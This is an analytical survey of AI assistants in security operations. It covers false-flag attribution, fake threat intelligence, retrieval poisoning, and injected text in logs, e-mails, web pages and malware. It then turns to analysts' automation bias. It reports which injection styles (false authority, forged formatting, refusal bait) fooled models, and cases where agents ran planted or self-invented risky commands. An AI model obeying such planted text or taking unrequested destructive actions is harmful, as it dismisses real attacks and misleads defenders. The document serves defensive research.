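Researchers soon found similarities to several known groups. The malware erased files by overwriting them with zeros in 4,096-byte blocks, much like a tool used by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. SecurityWeek reported that other evidence pointed to Sofacy, a group widely believed to work for the Russian state, and that the security company Intezer had found links to China. On 14 February, Recorded Future declined to name a culprit in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) and warned that the mixture of clues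 might itself be a false flag.

The most convincing clue was the file's Rich header. Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows programs add this hidden record of the tools and versions used. The header in the file-erasing component was identical to one in Lazarus malware, which suggested that the same people had built both on the same system.

Kaspersky's researchers describe in Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* how they checked the header against the rest of the file. According to the header, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, a 1990s toolset. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out, and it contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The attackers had copied the header from Lazarus malware.

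The researchers also found another version of the component with a header that appeared genuine. Its timestamp was 10:42 on the day of the attack, less than two hours after the malware struck hotels in Pyeongchang. The attackers had probably built this version in a hurry and forgotten to add the forged header. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) reports another mismatch. The malware in the North Korean attacks was protected with passwords of more than 30 characters, while Olympic Destroyer used "123". In October 2020 the British government blamed Russia for the attack, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a cyber-law reference work.

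A model that summarised the published reports in mid-February 2018 could not have exposed the forgery, because the proof was in the file, not in the reports. It could only have repeated Recorded Future's doubts. If it had shortened "resembles Lazarus" to "Lazarus", it would have given the analyst the false attribution the attackers intended.

Attackers who use AI agents can also plant false clues about those agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes traps that make an attacking agent produce text that defenders can use to infer which model drives it. The method picked the right model out of 15 at least 90% of the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became less reliable, but the rest of the models' text still helped to identify them.

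### Fake reports and poisoned feeds

Anyone can publish a false report about an attack, without the skill needed to forge malware. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) tested whether professionals would notice fake texts. They trained GPT-2, an early, small language model, on security news, vulnerability records and reports about attackers. They then gave it the first sentence of each of 56 real texts and had it write the rest. One of the fakes described APT41, a Chinese group, as Russian and based in Moscow.

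Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience each labelled 28 real texts and 28 fakes as true or false, without access to a search engine. Together they accepted 220 of the 280 fakes (79%) and 206 of the 280 real texts (74%). The paper reports an overall accuracy of 36.8%, but its counts work out to 47.5%, about the same as random guessing.

Because the participants accepted about three-quarters of everything they read, the 79% figure suggests that they could not tell the fakes from the real texts by reading alone, rather than that they were gullible. At work they could have looked up APT41 and found the error, but they would not have been told that some of the texts were fake, as they were in the study. The participants tended to catch the fakes with clumsy language, and GPT-2 made mistakes that newer models would not. According to *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues,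 2025), *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected*, a 2025 study, also concluded that people cannot distinguish generated threat intelligence from real reports, whatever their background.

Jia and colleagues studied how models respond to fake threat intelligence. Many assistants search a collection of reports and feeds for relevant passages and base their answers on them. An attacker can poison the collection by publishing false material in one of its sources. In one demonstration, the researchers wrote a blog post stating that a domain was a harmless part of a browser extension and that analysts should suppress alerts about it. In the scenario, the attacker publishes the post before using the domain to spread malware, when nobody else has written about the domain. That single post was enough for the model to call the domain benign. In a SOC, this could lead to a real threat being dismissed.

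The researchers' defence, AuthRank, scores each document by how well other documents in the collection support it, and tells the model to prefer those with high scores. With AuthRank, the model answered that it did not know whether the domain was malicious. The researchers also planted ten false passages for each of five questions about known groups, including some that called the Russian group Cozy Bear Chinese. The model answered four questions correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which its search had returned only false passages.

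Five cases are too few to give a success rate, and Jia and colleagues do not report how the model answered those questions without AuthRank. The method also has a drawback, particularly for threat intelligence, because few other documents support an honest report of a new attack, so the report scores low when analysts need it most.

To measure how readily models accept an attribution planted in a single report, Qian added one false sentence to each of 45 reports, blaming the attack on a different organisation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the false attribution in 73% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 96%. The false claim was enough without an instruction to the model, which attackers often include in the text they hide in logs.

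Qian did not run this test on GPT-6.1-Sol, so the rates may not hold for more capable models. It is also unclear how far the two models were at fault, because their task was to extract what the report stated, and a person who saw only the altered report might have given the same answer. A SOC that reviewed only low-confidence answers would still let many planted details through, because in the same set of tests the models were as confident about planted details as about true ones.

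No study has measured how often analysts accept an attribution that a model invented or copied from a planted report. Ranade's participants judged texts without a model's advice, and neither Mezzi and colleagues nor Qian tested analysts. Researchers could measure this by giving analysts several reports and a summary that attributes an attack to a group none of the reports mentions, then counting how many analysts repeat the name.

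## Text that attackers write into logs, e-mails and files

Planting text in a log is easier than planting a false threat report, because the SOC already collects the log, while an attacker has to publish the report and hope that the SOC's tools pick it up. A web server records the address each visitor requests, the browser name sent with the request and the user name typed into the login form, even if the login fails. The visitor chooses all three. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) also lists the contents of web requests and the domain names that a computer looks up as fields an attacker can fill.

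Attackers control more of the text in e-mails and files. The sender of a phishing e-mail writes the body and many of the headers, and a malware writer chooses the program's product description and any text stored inside it. Attackers can also use error messages to get text into logs. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that applications usually log the input that caused an error, so any user can put a sentence into a company's cloud logs without special access. Attackers cannot write prose into fields that the server fills in, such as the time of a request.

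A SOC cannot simply hide the fields that attackers write from its model, because those fields often contain the evidence of an attack. In an SQL injection, for example, the attacker puts database commands into a web address or form, and the log of that request may be the only trace. The same request can also contain text meant to influence the model that assesses it.

### From a log field to a verdict

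Suppose the attacker behind the Singapore login puts a false claim of approval in the browser field. The login service stores the claim and the SIEM copies it into a field, where it has no effect because a search program treats it as a string of characters. When the alert fires, the assistant's software retrieves the record and pastes it into the model's prompt below the SOC's instructions. The model receives the prompt as one stretch of text and has to infer from the wording and layout which parts are instructions and which are evidence.

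If the model treats the claim as true, it may label the alert benign, leave the unknown device out of its summary or recommend no action. The error can then spread to a colleague who reads the summary in a ticket, or to a second model that uses it to recommend a response, and neither may have the original record. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) calls this "evidence-chain contamination". Each step can look reasonable on its own, and the final report may contain none of the planted words.

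### How often planted text changed the output

Pandey and Bhujang measured this in May 2026 with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. For each task they generated 200 artificial logs, 120 of them from attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing. They added text to one field of each attack log and left the harmless logs alone. The text belonged to one of four classes:

- **Direct commands** tell the model to disregard its instructions and call the activity harmless.
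- **False authority** poses as a note from someone in the SOC who has already cleared the activity.
- **Imitated formatting** copies the markers around a log entry, so that the entry seems to end and a finished verdict seems to follow.
- **Disguised commands** are made to look like encoded data.

The model had to label each log, summarise the incident and recommend a response. The researchers ran each of these three tasks with each of the four classes under four defence settings, which made 48 conditions. With no defence, the software pasted the log fields into the prompt as they were. The structured prompt put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The keyword filter added to the structured prompt a program that blanked out suspicious phrases. Constrained output used the structured prompt without the filter, but forced the answer into a fixed label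 or a prewritten sentence.

An attack on labelling succeeded if the model called the malicious log benign. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised no action or discouraged escalation. Successful attacks on summaries included those where the model left out the attack, accepted the planted claim or concluded that the activity was benign when the log contradicted this.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Structured prompt | Keyword filter | Constrained output |
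|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label: imitated formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary: direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: imitated formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response: direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Response: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
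| Response: imitated formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average, including disguised commands | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Disguised commands had a success rate of 0%, so the table has no separate rows for them. They are still useful as a rough control. Pandey and Bhujang do not report how the model handled the attack logs without planted text, but this result suggests that it would seldom have missed these attacks.

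The averages overstate how well the defences work because they give equal weight to commands that hardly ever worked, which an attacker has no reason to use. For false authority and imitated formatting alone, the average success rate was about 51% without a defence, 33% with the structured prompt, 23% with the keyword filter and 24% with constrained output. Under constrained output, an attacker who happened to choose the more effective text for each task would still have changed 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

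Adding a defence did not always reduce the number of successful attacks. Attacks that claimed false authority changed 15% of labels with the structured prompt, but 33% when the researchers also constrained the output. With 120 attack logs per condition, the margin of error is about seven to nine percentage points, so this increase is probably real, but the increase from 15% to 22% under the keyword filter may be chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice makes a model that has accepted the false authority more likely to answer "benign". They did not test this explanation, and the labels they list for this defence include "suspicious", which should have given the model a middle option.

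### Why summaries were the easiest target

When a model labels a log entry, there is a correct answer, and an SQL injection contains obvious signs of what it is. To summarise the entry, the model must decide which evidence matters, what to omit and how to express doubt, and planted text can influence each of these decisions. In one example, a log contained an unmistakable SQL injection followed by a forged end marker and a forged verdict, and the model described the log as routine traffic.

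Part of the gap between tasks is also due to the scoring. An attack on a summary counted as a success if it softened the description, but an attack on a label counted only if it changed the label to "benign". Smaller downgrades were rare (under 8% in every condition), so counting them would not have closed the gap.

A SOC that searched summaries for unexpected benign verdicts would have missed the most successful form of manipulation, imitated formatting. It distorted 96% of undefended summaries, but Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit benign labels among them. The distorted summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. The count is a little puzzling, because the summary printed as an example does say that the log "has been classified as benign". Pandey and Bhujang are still right that a program that looks for a particular word cannot detect a missing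 fact.

These percentages come from one small, old model reading artificial logs. Real logging systems cut off long fields and rearrange others, which could help or hinder an attacker. The model had no tools to look for more evidence. No analyst read its output, so the study measures how often planted text changed the model's answer, not how often an analyst would have accepted that answer.

The rates may not apply to other models, as the researchers' own attempt at prediction shows. They wrote a program that simulated a model's answers based on earlier research. It predicted that direct commands would suppress 92% of attack logs when there was no defence, but the actual figure was 0%. Its prediction of 95% for imitated formatting in undefended summaries was almost exactly right. Models had evidently become more resistant to direct commands since the earlier research, but not to imitated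 formatting.

### Tests on newer models

Dai and Guerra-Manzanares came closest to repeating the experiment on newer models, in November 2026. They gave four models 64 poisoned cases for each of four tasks: rating an alert's severity, summarising an incident, recommending a response and extracting indicators of compromise. Each case combined evidence such as an alert, a log and a ticket. Some planted texts gave a direct cue, some passed for routine notes, some were spread over several records, and some stayed in the model's stored notes for later steps.

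The raw failure rates for severity are misleading, because they include cases that the models also got wrong without any planted text. The second column of the table therefore counts only cases that the model got right on the clean evidence and wrong on the poisoned version, as a share of all cases. The third column gives the same share after a filter had removed suspicious text.

| Model | Wrong on poisoned evidence | Right on clean evidence, wrong on poisoned | Same, with filter |
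|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 19% | 28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 56% | 25% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 25% | 31% |

Planted text still made about a fifth to a quarter of the severity ratings wrong. Not all of these errors were false dismissals, because the scoring required an exact match. A model that rated a critical alert "high" was marked wrong, although an analyst would still have read the alert.

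Summaries did better here than in Pandey and Bhujang's study. Without a defence, 8% to 23% of them failed, and some of those might have failed on clean evidence too. Better models may be one reason. Another may be the scoring, which let a summary pass with only half of the required points if it did not rely on the planted instruction. Direct cues were also the most damaging class for severity ratings, at 27%, whereas Pandey and Bhujang's direct commands never changed a label. It is unclear from these studies whether labels or summaries are more exposed in general, so a SOC would have to test its own tasks.

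Filtering the evidence made the severity ratings worse for all four models. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares attribute this to lost context, since the filter deletes every line that contains a suspicious phrase. The planted phrase may also be a useful clue, because ordinary users do not write notes to a SOC's model. Filtering did more harm when the task was to extract indicators. With a broad filter, the models recovered between 51% and 75% of the indicators, whereas three of them had recovered at least 97% with no defence.

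The researchers' own defence, StateFence, handles indicators by copying addresses and domains from the original evidence before filtering the rest. For severity, it checks the model's rating against fixed rules, and errors of the kind in the second column fell to between 2% and 6%. That result is weak evidence of how well StateFence would work against other attacks, because some rules seem to fit the test cases too closely. For example, one rule sets the rating to critical if the evidence mentions a global administrator, impossible travel and access to mail or files, which is close to programming in the answer to a test case.

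Dai and Guerra-Manzanares tested GPT-5.4 behind three published filters on a second set of cases, drawn from public security data. Planted text still changed 12% to 17% of the model's answers from right to wrong, averaged over the tasks.

### Agents that can act on what they read

An assistant that accepts planted text gives a bad answer, but an agent with tools can do damage directly. Shah tested this in April 2026 with agents that debug cloud systems. Their work differs from SOC work, but it also consists of reading logs and deciding what to do about them. Eight models read logs containing 32 planted commands, five times each, and could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The test software intercepted every command before it took effect.

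Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54% and GPT-4o in 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. When Shah told the models to report their findings without running any fixes, Llama's rate fell to 30% and every other model's to 2% or less. Removing an agent's permission to act would be safer, since it does not depend on the model following an instruction.

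The successful texts tended to look like routine paperwork. GPT-4o did not carry out a blatant command in any of five trials, but in all five it carried out a command that cited an invented company procedure. The invented procedure resembles the false authority that worked best on labels in Pandey and Bhujang's study.

Models sometimes recognised an attack and were still influenced by it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted text in 115 of its 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but in 31 trials it ran other risky commands that it came up with itself. It ran no risky commands when the logs were harmless. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and ran the rest.

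Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside the logs. Shah attributes this to the surrounding timestamps and error messages, which make a planted command look like normal log content. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tools that help analysts take malware apart. In a study by Crawford and colleagues, a filter caught all 20 attacks in plain lists of a program's text, but only 15 of 24 in reconstructed code. When the attackers adapted their text to the filter, 13 of 20 attacks got past it.

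Dividing the work among several agents can make these attacks more likely to succeed. According to *When Binaries Talk Back*, Chang and colleagues found that planted text made a single GPT-4o agent run an attacker's code in 2% to 4% of attempts. In Magentic-One, a system in which one agent delegates to others, the figure was 72% to 80%. They attribute the difference to handoffs, because an agent that receives a task from another agent sees only part of the context.

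### Planted text in real malware

Attackers already put prose meant for AI tools in their malware. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes 84 samples that contain such prose. They come from four malware families, and the security company Cisco Talos collected them between January 2025 and July 2026.

The earliest example is FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI tools, falsely describes the script as a harmless piece of arithmetic. Comments have no effect when a program runs, so this one can only be meant for a reader. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Copying it takes no effort, so its spread does not show that it works.

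The evidence on whether such text works is mixed. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described Skynet, apparently unfinished malware with a direct command to report that the file was clean. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the command. Talos had more success with later samples, but the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of test runs. Fetterman adds that the text has to be readable to work, so defenders can always search for it.

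Several attackers in 2026 tried to stop the analysis instead of changing its result. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware that opens with a long comment about nuclear and biological weapons. A model that refuses to discuss such subjects might stop before it reaches the malicious code. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports the same trick in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. ESET also mentions a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would reach its input limit before it got to the malware.

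SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt in a Mac backdoor that it links with high confidence to North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages, laid out to imitate an AI triage tool's prompt. They report expired credentials, a lack of memory and repeated failures, so that an agent might treat its session as broken and stop.

The effect of a refusal or a breakdown depends on how the SOC's software handles unfinished analyses. The planted text draws attention to the file if the software passes every unfinished analysis to a person, but the malware gets through if the software treats the lack of a verdict as a lack of evidence. A SOC needs a rule for refusals even when no attacker is involved, because GPT-5 flagged some ordinary defensive questions in SIABench as policy violations. Schneier notes that conventional detection methods still work on the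 spyware because they do not depend on a model reading the comment.

SentinelLABS and ESET describe attempts but do not report that the planted text affected any model. Check Point's and Talos's results come from their own tests, not from a victim's systems. Successes would be harder to find than attempts. A researcher can spot planted text in any sample that reaches them, but if the text misled a SOC's model, the SOC would have closed the alert and might have no reason to look at the file again.

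*Clouding the Mirror* (2026) examines models that judge whether a web page is a phishing site. An attacker can hide instructions in the page that the model will read but a human visitor will not see. The researchers report that this worked in controlled experiments, against existing detection systems and on real phishing sites. An analyst who opened such a page to check the model's verdict would not see the instructions that had produced it.

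### Misleading context without instructions

An attacker can mislead a model with a false fact, without giving it instructions. For example, two models blamed the wrong group after Qian added a single false sentence to threat reports. The people behind false flags such as Olympic Destroyer used the same principle on human investigators.

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested such text on malware analysis. They took 50 malicious Windows programs and added text to each that presented it as a legitimate security product and gave innocent reasons for its suspicious features. Real security software also records keystrokes and watches other programs, so these explanations fitted the evidence. The added text never ran and did not change how the programs behaved.

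Before the change, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the 50 programs as malicious. With the false story, it classified 30 of those 35 as benign. Inserting direct commands instead changed none of its classifications. The story also worked on 16 of 40 Linux programs. Training a model to ignore commands in untrusted text does not address this attack, because the story contains only claims about the program.

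GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more resistant. They often kept their verdicts but lowered the severity or their stated confidence. A lower severity rating can still help an attacker in a SOC that handles the most severe alerts first, because an analyst will get to the file later.

A prompt telling the model to verify such claims roughly halved the number of benign verdicts, but the model still judged 43% of the malicious programs benign. It could check the claims only against the file itself, and the attacker had written much of that content.

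Research on software review shows similar effects. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real security flaws from AI reviewers. The attackers had refined the descriptions over repeated attempts, and cruder versions sometimes backfired by arousing suspicion. Shahriar and colleagues told eight models that an earlier automated check had found a piece of code safe or vulnerable, and this influenced all eight. It mainly changed how readily they reported a flaw, and had less effect on their ability to tell flawed code from sound code.

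The results do not all agree. *Trusting the Tool* also cites a test by Thornton on 100 samples, in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. Results may differ partly because of how well the false context fits the evidence and whether the attacker can keep trying.

Some of this deception is much older than language models. The macOS.Gaslight backdoor starts itself under a name that imitates an Apple system service, a common disguise that can fool a person as easily as a model. In the Singapore case, the attacker could give the unknown device a name that follows the company's naming scheme, or send the help desk a message about a business trip. Neither contains instructions, so a filter that looks for them would miss both. To detect the deception, the analyst or the agent has to check a source that the attacker does not control, such as the company's device inventory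 or the employee's manager.

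## Why analysts accept a machine's verdict

An analyst could catch many of a model's mistakes by checking the original records or the company's device inventory. Psychologists were studying why people skip such checks long before language models existed, often with pilots as cockpits became more automated. Their theories fit SOC work well. There are few experiments on security triage itself, many of them used students, and their results conflict. Unlike a randomised trial at Microsoft, none of the experiments described here gave analysts wrong verdicts from a language model.

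### Warnings and silence

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early research on automation bias, treat it as a mental shortcut. Checking every instrument takes effort and an automated aid is usually right, so people accept its answer instead of checking for themselves. As a result, they follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and miss problems that the aid does not report (errors of omission).

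*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* describes a test in which people handled exactly the same events with and without an automated aid. People also miss things without an aid, but the comparison showed that the omission errors came from having one. However, the aid modestly improved people's performance on the events where it worked properly, so removing it would also have had a drawback.

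In a SOC, omission errors are the more dangerous of the two because attacks are rare. Suppose ten alerts in a queue of 1,000 come from attacks, and an assistant misclassifies 10% of the attacks and 10% of the harmless alerts. It labels 108 alerts malicious, of which nine are attacks. An analyst who checks these finds one attack in every twelve alerts, and each false alarm takes only the time needed to dismiss it. The assistant labels the other 892 alerts benign, and one of them is an attack. An analyst who stops reading the alerts labelled benign avoids 89% of the work and misses one attack in 892 alerts. If only 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks, as at the US supercomputing centre, the analyst would miss about one in 90,000.

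Experience does little to correct analysts' habit of accepting the assistant's verdicts. Analysts discover a false alarm when they investigate it, but they may never learn that the assistant dismissed a real attack. Suppose an attacker plants text that makes the assistant miss five of the ten attacks instead of one. More than 99% of its benign verdicts would still be right, so an analyst who judged the assistant by its record would hardly notice the change.

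### Attention and trust

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey explain that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. An analyst with a long queue may check the assistant's sources less often because other alerts are waiting, without ever deciding to trust the assistant. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not overcome it.

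The evidence on training is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, although Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. In the same experiment, crews of two made both types of error as often as people working alone, which is discouraging for a SOC that relies on a second analyst to catch errors.

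Trust also affects how closely people check. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that people rely on trust when a system is too complex to understand fully, as a language model is for almost anyone who uses one. They define misuse as relying on a machine when one should not, and disuse as rejecting its help when it would have been useful. A SOC should therefore want its analysts to trust the assistant as much as its performance justifies, which may differ between types of alert. For example, the agents in the LEGION test found most of the evidence in many attacks but did poorly on slow invoice fraud. An analyst who had seen only the good results could easily trust the agents too much when investigating that type of fraud.

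People sometimes rely on machines too little. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved their performance, but participants gave them too little weight, and the better the aid was, the more of its potential benefit they wasted.

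Other experiments found that people who are told how often an alarm is correct act on about that share of its warnings. This is inefficient. If an alarm is right 75% of the time, someone who follows a random 75% of its warnings will make the right choice in 62.5% of cases, while someone who follows every warning will do so in 75%. When people could not check the alarm, they tended to obey all of its warnings or ignore them all.

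The effort of checking may explain why these results conflict with the research on automation bias. A participant who already has the evidence on the screen can form an opinion without further work, and may then prefer it to the machine's. A SOC analyst often has to run several searches before forming an opinion, and can avoid them by accepting the assistant's verdict.

Analysts also disagree about how they want to share work with machines. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* and found that they wanted tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated. But most of Thurner's interviewees preferred assistance to full automation. The survey covered automation in general, which may explain part of the difference. If its result holds for language models, many analysts dislike having a model propose a verdict and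 a person decide.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

An analyst may miss an attack because they cannot tell it from ordinary activity, or because they find it suspicious but not enough to escalate. Signal detection theory separates these causes by distinguishing sensitivity, the ability to tell attacks from harmless events, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before calling something an attack.

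In the usual version of signal detection theory, each alert has a score for how suspicious it seems to the analyst. Scores for harmless alerts form a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for attacks form an equally wide curve around a higher number, called d′ ("d-prime"), which measures sensitivity. The analyst escalates every alert that scores above a threshold called the criterion.

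| Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Attacks escalated | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | 84% | 2% |

The analysts in the top two rows are equally good at recognising attacks, but the one who demands more evidence misses more of them and raises fewer false alarms. Only better sensitivity, as in the bottom row, reduces false alarms without increasing missed attacks. Researchers calculate d′ by converting both percentages to standard deviations and subtracting one from the other. In the top row, 84% corresponds to +1 and 16% to −1, so d′ is 2.

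The best criterion depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 1% of alerts are attacks, an analyst with a d′ of 2 who only wants to be right as often as possible should set the criterion at 3.3, and will catch about 10% of the attacks. If missing an attack does 99 times as much harm as a needless escalation, the best criterion drops to 1, and the analyst catches 84%.

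In the queue of 1,000 alerts, a benign verdict from the assistant lowers the chance of an attack from one in 100 to one in 892. An analyst who weighs misses and false alarms as before should now raise the criterion from 1 to about 2.1. At that level, the analyst would accept 54% of the assistant's false dismissals and overrule the rest. This assumes that the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, which is optimistic when both read the same logs.

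A high acceptance rate therefore does not prove automation bias, because an analyst who reads everything and weighs it correctly may still accept many wrong verdicts. But accepting them is reasonable only if the analyst knows how often the assistant errs. If planted text made the assistant miss five attacks instead of one, the best criterion for overruling it would fall to about 1.3, and the analyst should overrule 76% of the false dismissals. An analyst who did not know about the planted text would keep demanding too much evidence.

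Automation bias in the stricter sense also reduces sensitivity, because an analyst who does not open the logs cannot tell a false dismissal from a correct one. Changing how much evidence the analyst requires before escalating an alert does not help. A reminder of the damage a missed attack can do might help an analyst who reads the evidence but requires too much of it, whereas one who has stopped reading needs to see the evidence again.

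Laboratory studies support the idea that people demand more evidence when targets are rare. *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people at Sandia National Laboratories spent about two hours looking for a perfect letter T among Ls in 1,000 images. The target appeared in 500, 100 or 10 of the images, or only in the last one. The rarer the target was, the more inclined people were to answer that there was no threat. Earlier academic studies, in which as few as 0.078% of images contained a target, found detection rates below 27%.

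Speed and colleagues then repeated the test with videos of a simulated security fence. They found the change in criterion again, but they had only 12 participants and the intruders were too easy to spot. Searching for a letter also differs from investigating an alert, because the picture already contains everything the person needs.

### Experiments on security alerts

Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) argue in *Humans and Automation* that adding automated tools to a SOC can make over-reliance worse, because each tool produces more alerts and leaves analysts less able to examine any one of them. Analysts have reported missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts. These reports show that the problem exists, but not how often it happens or how much of it is due to the tools. Tilbury and Flowerday add that most research on improving SOCs has been technical, with too little attention to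 the people who work there.

The most relevant experiment used the same sort of alert as the Singapore login. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) gave 52 volunteers, many of them students, a guide to judging "impossible travel" alerts and asked them to act as junior analysts. Each alert listed the two cities, the time between logins, the number of failed attempts and the likelihood that the user had connected through a virtual private network, which can make someone appear to be elsewhere. False alarms made up half of the 50 alerts in one group and 86% in the other.

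| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Attacks escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alerts that were attacks (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The two groups did not differ significantly in how many attacks they caught. This is weak evidence that false alarms do no harm, because each person in the 86% group saw only seven attacks, so missing one more would lower their score by 14 percentage points.

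Layman and Roden conclude that a lower rate of false alarms would make analysts more accurate, but most of the difference they point to can be explained without any change in analysts' judgement, because the two groups saw different proportions of attacks. On average, the group with 50% false alarms escalated 78% of the attacks and about 28% of the harmless alerts. If they had judged the 86% group's alerts in the same way, only about 31% of their escalations would have been attacks, close to the 86% group's median of 33%.

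False alarms slowed people down, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had become complacent. Participants in the group with an 86% false alarm rate spent an average of 21 seconds on each alert, compared with 16 in the other group. One of them reported escalating many doubtful alerts to avoid missing a threat. But these participants knew that their task was to find attacks, and one in seven of their alerts was real. According to Layman and Roden, Sawyer and Hancock found that people became worse at detecting malicious e-mails as the e-mails became rarer, but this effect appeared only at a false alarm rate of 99%. Layman and Roden describe rates above 90% as typical and add that many tools reach 99%, so the effect may matter in some SOCs but not in others.

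The alerts people have seen before may also matter. In another experiment that Layman and Roden describe, Dutt and colleagues trained people on alerts of which either 52% or 12% were real threats, then tested everyone on a set with 32%. Those who had trained with more threats caught more threats in the test and raised fewer false alarms. An analyst who works for months without seeing a successful attack may therefore have trouble recognising one, besides demanding more evidence.

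Changing the reliability of a detection tool does not always change how people perform. Cooke (2019), in *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation and Reliability*, had 172 psychology students look for intrusions with a simulated tool that was 60%, 80% or 95% reliable. Some versions flagged almost anything unusual, some flagged very little, and others combined the two. Cooke found no differences in performance or in how well the students understood the state of the network. Students without security training may have been unable to use even the best tool well, so we can conclude little about professionals from this result.

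### Correct verdicts without correct reasons

A SOC that keeps a person in charge usually assumes that the person can judge whether the model's reasons make sense. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested something close to this assumption with 12 full-time analysts from a SOC in German-speaking Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own SOC, using their normal tools, and to write down the reason for each verdict. They had no AI assistance, because the SOC did not use any and the exercise forbade it.

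| Case | Correct verdicts (of 12) | With a valid explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan (harmless) | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic that a firewall rule allowed (harmless) | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server (real) | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check (harmless) | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions from an unstable wireless connection (harmless) | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined malicious script (real) | 10 | 4 |

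The analysts gave the correct verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but they supported it with a technically valid reason in only 22 (31%). The paper's figures for individual cases add up to 23 valid reasons rather than 22. A larger discrepancy affects the Windows case, which the paper lists as a false alarm but describes in a footnote as a true one because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, the share of correct verdicts falls to 75%.

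The score of 83% is also less impressive than it looks, since calling every case harmless would have scored 67%. In 24 decisions on the two real threats, the analysts wrongly dismissed the threat four times and left one answer blank. Security software had already stopped both threats, and one analyst explained a verdict with the words "action was prevented, it is OK". But a computer that tries to connect to an attacker's server can still be infected even if the connection is blocked.

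The gap between verdicts and reasons was clearest for the developer traffic. Eleven analysts recognised it as harmless, but only one could explain why, and some of the others said it felt normal. Suppose an assistant had correctly labelled the alert benign but invented a nightly backup as the reason. Ten of those eleven analysts had written nothing that would contradict that reason. An assistant could dismiss a real data theft with the same false explanation.

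A fluent explanation may also persuade analysts to abandon a correct intuition. An analyst might feel that something is wrong with the Singapore login but be unable to say what, while the explanation cites times, devices and addresses. Moosmann and colleagues did not test this, and recognising a bad explanation may be easier than writing a good one. Good explanations could also help, since nearly all the information that the analysts described as missing was in the logs or the asset database, and an assistant could have shown it to them.

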